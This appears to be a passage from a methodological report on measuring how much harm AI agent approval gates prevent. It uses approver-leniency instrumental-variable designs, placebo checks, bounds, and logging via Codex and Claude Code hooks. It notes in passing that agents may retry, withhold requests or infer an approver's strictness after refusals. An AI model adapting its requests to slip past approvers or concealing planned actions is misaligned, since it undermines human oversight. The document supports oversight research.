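A consequence that follows every block in the same way, whoever the approver is, causes an error only when the analyst wants to estimate something narrower than the effect of blocking. Differences in what approvers do besides approving or blocking are more serious because they also distort the estimated effect of blocking. A study therefore has to prevent those differences, but it doesn't have to stop agents from reacting to refusals.

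Nobody has measured any of these errors for AI agents. The sizes given so far for edits, reasons, watching and learning come from worked examples.

### Why errors can cancel

Only the difference between what strict and lenient approvers prevent through second channels causes an error, so large effects cancel if they are equally large on both sides. In the worked example, A ends with 44 harms and B, after 200 more refusals, with 14, so the estimate is 30/200, or 0.15. Suppose A stops 11 harms by watching and B prevents 7 by editing. The estimate becomes

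(33 − 7)/200 = 0.13

This estimate is close to 0.15 only because B's editing adds 0.035, which offsets most of the 0.055 that A's watching subtracts. Replacing A with someone who makes the same decisions but never watches raises the estimate to 37/200, or 0.185, although the blocked actions are no more dangerous.

The direction of the total error depends on what else strict approvers do. If they also edit, watch and explain more, the errors generally push the estimate up. If lenient approvers watch more to make up for blocking less, that extra watching pushes the estimate down. The evidence on Claude Code users is compatible with both patterns. Adding approvers to the study reduces the error only if these habits are unrelated to block rates, as average exclusion requires.

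Retries, standing permissions and withheld requests cause a different kind of error, because they change the number of blocks in the log. A better log can correct that count, but some approvers may still watch more closely than others.

### Making approvers differ only in strictness

An automated reviewer is the easiest approver to study because a company can make it stricter without changing much else. OpenAI describes Auto-review in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning the agent keeps the same sandbox and limits. Companies can rewrite part of the policy the reviewer applies, so a company could write a strict and a lenient version and run the same reviewer model with each. Both versions should keep the rules against the most dangerous actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, even though the study then can't measure how much harm those rules prevent.

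When A and B are human approvers, comparing them mixes strictness with every other difference between the two people. A better design would vary strictness within each person, for example by changing what the approval screen shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four such screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, and many of those looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a report that it had built from data the user wanted kept private.

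Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action blocked 27% of all requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions, the exact action, the relevant history and a statement of the combined consequence blocked 45%. If each approver saw the short description in a random half of their sessions and the fuller information in the rest, habits such as watching the agent closely would be present in both halves. The gap in blocking rates would be smaller in ordinary work, where few requests are unsafe. If 1% of requests were unsafe, the study's approval rates imply a gap of about 6 percentage points.

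### The design, step by step

1. Draw the approver or policy at random after the agent submits a request. The request then can't depend on who will review it, except through what the agent has learned from earlier decisions. To estimate the effect of blocking, the company should make one draw for the whole session, when the first request arrives. Separate draws for each request are better for estimating the harm of the blocked action. This step alone leaves every second channel open.

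2. Hide the approver's identity from the agent by removing names, labels and personal settings from everything it reads. The agent then can't tailor its requests to an approver it recognises. After several refusals in a session, it may still infer that its approver is strict.

3. Fix the denial message and the time before the agent receives it. Codex and Claude Code already add a standard instruction to each denial, so the company would only need to replace the reviewer's own reason with a fixed sentence and save the original in the log. Timing needs attention because the full screen in Hossain and colleagues' study doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds. Holding every answer for the same interval removes that difference. The agent can still react to being refused, which is part of the effect of blocking.

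4. Let someone other than the approver monitor the agent after approval, on the same schedule in every session and without knowing who approved its actions. If a session reaches a denial limit, the same person or rule should take over in both groups. This removes differences in watching. The monitor will still find more to stop in the lenient group, so the estimate describes blocking when such a monitor is present.

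5. Turn off editing, or record edits as a separate decision together with the original command. Turning it off closes the channel, while recording edits only makes them visible. To separate the effect of an edit from that of a block, the company needs a further group, such as strict approvers who can't edit. The gate should also check that the command the agent runs is the one the approver saw, as the system built by Hossain and colleagues does.

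6. Reset memory between sessions. Each session should begin without notes or standing permissions from earlier ones, and with the same version of the model. Codex saves session transcripts on the user's computer by default. The analyst needs those transcripts, but the agent shouldn't be able to read them. Resetting memory prevents learning from one session to the next, though not within a session, and human approvers will still remember earlier sessions.

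7. Log every action, including requests that the agent drafts but doesn't submit. In the survey of developers who supervise agents, only a fifth of respondents said they logged or audited the agents' actions, but the tools exist. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can trigger a developer's own script before a tool call, when a call needs a permission decision, and when auto mode denies one. Calls that appear only in the first of these logs ran without a permission decision, or a fixed rule stopped them. None of the three logs contains an action that the agent considered and dropped. To find those, the company could have the agent list its planned actions before the random draw and compare the list with what it later submits. This reveals withheld requests but doesn't prevent them.

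Some channels remain even after all seven steps. An approver can phone the engineer who owns a system or repair a problem by hand. Users who see repeated refusals may do the work themselves or change what they ask for.

The standard errors have to reflect how the company assigned approvers. When one draw assigns a whole batch of cases, Chyn and colleagues advise clustering the standard errors by batch. They also advise leaving out the whole batch, not just the single case, when measuring the decision-maker's strictness. For a gate that assigns whole sessions, the batch is the session.

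### The placebo check

To test whether the choice of approver still affects outcomes through a second channel, the analyst can examine requests for which it makes no difference to the decision. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, call this a zero-first-stage test, because the first stage, the effect of the assignment on the treatment (here, the decision), is zero for this group. If the assignment still changes the group's outcomes, it must do so through another channel.

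At a gate, this means that harm among always-approved requests should not differ by approver. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) states a stricter condition, that under the exclusion restriction the whole distribution of outcomes in such a group must be the same across approvers, not just the average.

In the earlier example where B sends warnings to engineers, the 700 always-approved requests lead to 14 harms (2.0%) under A and 10 (1.4%) under B. With so few requests, chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level, the analyst would need about 8,000 always-approved requests per approver.

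The most common kind of placebo check wouldn't find B's warnings, because B sends them after the random draw. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) reports that 75% of papers with a falsification test checked whether the instrument was related to variables such as earlier outcomes. At a gate, the same check would compare the histories of A's and B's sessions, which can expose a faulty draw. The paper also shows that wrong statistical adjustments can make these tests fail. If a rota assigns approvers, for example, the analyst has to adjust for shifts and request types, and a mistake there can look like a second channel. A simple random draw needs no such adjustments.

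### Finding always-approved requests

Comparing the requests that A approved with those that B approved is not a valid placebo check. Even in the worked example with no second channel, 4.9% of A's approved requests do harm, compared with 2.0% of B's, because A also approves the marginal requests. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld warn that neither the assignment nor the outcome should determine who is in the test group.

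Fixed rules can provide a suitable group. Actions that stay inside Codex's sandbox never reach the reviewer, and Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits within the project without asking the classifier. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider the test most credible when the first stage is zero by construction. For example, if genetic variants that affect the risk of prostate cancer are related to women's health, it can't be because of prostate cancer. File edits are more useful here than file reads, because reads rarely do harm and a check on them will nearly always pass.

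However, unreviewed actions can differ between A's and B's sessions even if the exclusion restriction holds. After a refusal, an agent may look for another solution inside the sandbox, and B refuses more often. Keeping only the actions before the first refusal doesn't help, since B's sessions would be cut off sooner. It is better to compare whole tasks, such as formatting code, that never led to a refusal in past logs. The analyst should choose these tasks before the study begins and run the check on new sessions.

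The most informative option is to collect a silent second verdict. Both approvers judge every request before a random draw determines whose verdict counts. The analyst can then see which 700 requests both would approve, which 200 only B would refuse and which 100 both would refuse, and these groups don't depend on the draw. Anthropic's trial with paid testers produced such double verdicts, but none of the commands ran, so there was no harm to compare. A second verdict is easy to collect when both approvers are models, but people who know that their answer might not count may take less care.

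Double verdicts also allow a better estimate, because the draw creates a randomised trial on the disputed requests and the analyst can compare those directly. If each group has 200 disputed requests, and A lets through 30 harms and B none, the estimate is 0.15, with no need to divide by the gap in block rates. B's warnings about always-approved requests no longer matter, because the comparison excludes those requests. Monotonicity isn't needed either, because the analyst can separately study requests that only A would refuse. A second channel can still bias the estimate if it affects the disputed requests. For example, if A stops a quarter of the harm by watching, the estimate falls to 0.11. The method also works best when each request has its own draw and the analyst can trace each harm to a single action, because earlier refusals in a session can change later requests.

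The placebo check can miss some channels. B's reasons for refusing may change what the agent does next, but B never gives such reasons on always-approved requests, which are the only ones the check uses. Imbens's advice to consider each group separately suggests a second check, on requests that both approvers would refuse. If the exclusion restriction holds, harm after those refusals shouldn't depend on which approver made them.

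### Using a failed check to correct the estimate

A failed check can still be useful because it shows how large the second channel is. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld re-examined research that used being Catholic as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school. The standard estimate was that attendance raised the chance of graduating by 25 percentage points. But being Catholic also predicted graduation among pupils at state middle schools, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Subtracting this direct effect reduced the estimate to 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.5.

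The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in the test group as in everyone else. B's warnings show what can go wrong. They prevent 4 harms per 700 always-approved requests, or 0.0057 each. Applying that figure to all requests lowers the estimate from 0.17 to

0.17 − 0.0057/0.20 = 0.14

This is too low, because B sends no warnings about the 300 requests B refuses. Applying the figure only to the 70% of requests that are always approved gives the correct 0.15. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld caution against relying too much on the corrected number and recommend using it to explore a range of possible errors.

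### Bounds on the error

Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, developed methods for instruments whose direct effect is probably small but may not be zero. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the direct effect and reports every answer consistent with it. For a gate, suppose second channels change the difference in harm between A and B by at most K per request, in either direction. Then

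true value = estimate ± K/(gap in block rates)

The table uses an estimate of 0.15 and a K of 0.005, or 5 harms per 1,000 requests.

| Gap in block rates | Error at most | Range for the true value | Harms per 1,000 that would explain the whole estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | ± 0.025 | 0.125 to 0.175 | 30 |
| 10 percentage points | ± 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 15 |
| 5 percentage points | ± 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 7.5 |
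| 2 percentage points | ± 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.40 | 3 |

With a 20-point gap, the blocked actions were clearly dangerous for any effect of the second channels within the assumed limit. With a 2-point gap and the same limit, the effect of each block could be anything from increasing harm to preventing 0.4 harms. The last column may be the easiest to use, because people who know the approvers can judge whether warnings, edits and watching could plausibly account for that many harms.

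These ranges leave out sampling error. With 1,000 requests per approver and a 20-point gap, sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.05 to 0.25. With a 2-point gap, the analyst would need about 48,000 requests per approver to reduce the standard error to 0.04, and the ± 0.25 range would remain.

Conley and colleagues also let the analyst assume a distribution instead of hard limits. Suppose the analyst expects B to prevent 2 more harms per 1,000 than A through second channels, with a standard deviation of 2. With a 20-point gap, the estimate falls from 0.15 to 0.14 and its standard error rises from 0.037 to 0.039. With a 2-point gap, the estimate would fall by 0.10, and uncertainty about the second channels alone would contribute 0.10 to the standard error.

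The method doesn't provide a value for K. The analyst can get one from a placebo check, as van Kippersluis and Rietveld propose, or from a count of the edits or interruptions that could have prevented damage. The bound is much tighter if the company collects silent second verdicts. A second channel that changes harm by at most 5 per 1,000 disputed requests can then move the estimate by at most 0.005, however small the gap.

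*Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) points out that methods like Conley's assume a linear outcome equation, which researchers usually justify by assuming the treatment affects everyone equally. The formula above allows effects to vary between requests, but it still needs monotonicity and applies only to marginal requests. Diegert and colleagues do not assume monotonicity, and they calculate ranges for averages over all cases.

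The simplest such range comes from the economist Charles Manski. If all 1,000 requests had run, at least 44 would have done harm, because 44 did under A. If all 100 requests that A blocked were harmful, the total would be 144, so the harm rate is between 4.4% and 14.4%. If A's second channels changed harm by at most 5 per 1,000, each end of the range would move by at most half a percentage point, because the calculation doesn't divide by the gap. The range is wide, but it covers the requests that every approver blocks, which the leniency estimate leaves out.

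### Would such a study resemble real supervision?

One objection is that few companies supervise agents the way this design requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the major agent platforms have moved beyond approval and refusal. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the action's details or adds information before it runs. A study with fixed messages, no edits and separate monitors would remove much of what these approvers contribute.

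The objection holds for some uses of the result. If refusals work largely because approvers give useful reasons, a study that removes those reasons will underestimate what refusals prevent in practice. The objection matters less when the goal is to learn how dangerous the agent's disputed actions are, because an approver's advice and edits make that danger harder to measure.

A company that wants to know what its approvers achieve as they normally work can estimate the total effect of assigning a stricter approver, which is the difference in harm between requests or sessions assigned to A and those assigned to B. This estimate requires chance assignment, but neither the exclusion restriction nor monotonicity, because it doesn't depend on how B prevents harm. When A watches and B edits, A ends with 33 harms and B with 7, so sending 1,000 such requests to B instead of A would prevent about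 26 harms. Dividing 26 by the 200 additional blocks to estimate the effect of each block gives 0.13, and this estimate does require the exclusion restriction.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a total effect of this kind for whole permission systems. It compares the systems as packages because they differed in several ways at once. In the full sample of 113 people, those who wrote standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, or about 1.4 fewer of the seven overreaching actions per person. This comparison requires random assignment, but it doesn't require knowing whether the rules, the prompts or people's attention made the difference. The study later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone, so the smaller, fully randomised sample is a safer basis for the comparison.

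The total effect applies only to A and B as they behave now. If the company told A to block as often as B, A might watch less closely, and harm might not fall by 26 per 1,000. The company also has to weigh the prevented harm against the work that B stops, since 170 of the 200 marginal requests would have done no damage.

| Question | Estimate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Would sending requests to B instead of A reduce harm? | Difference in harm per request | Chance assignment |
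| How much harm does one more refusal prevent, including what the agent does next? | Difference in harm over whole sessions, divided by the difference in blocks | Chance assignment, exclusion, monotonicity |
| How dangerous were the actions that only B would refuse? | Harm from those actions when A's verdict counts | Silent second verdicts, a draw for each request, and no one stepping in after A approves |

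A company can keep some realism by leaving a channel open in a random half of sessions. For example, B could give its usual reasons in half of them and a fixed message in the other half, while A always uses the fixed message. In the earlier example, B's reasons prevent 5 later harms per 1,000 requests, so the total effect would be 35 harms prevented per 1,000 with reasons and 30 without, and the estimates per block would be 0.175 and 0.15. The company would learn what the reasons add as well as what the refusals prevent. It would need more data, because if A's sessions are also split in half, the difference between the two estimates has twice the standard error of a single estimate from all the sessions.
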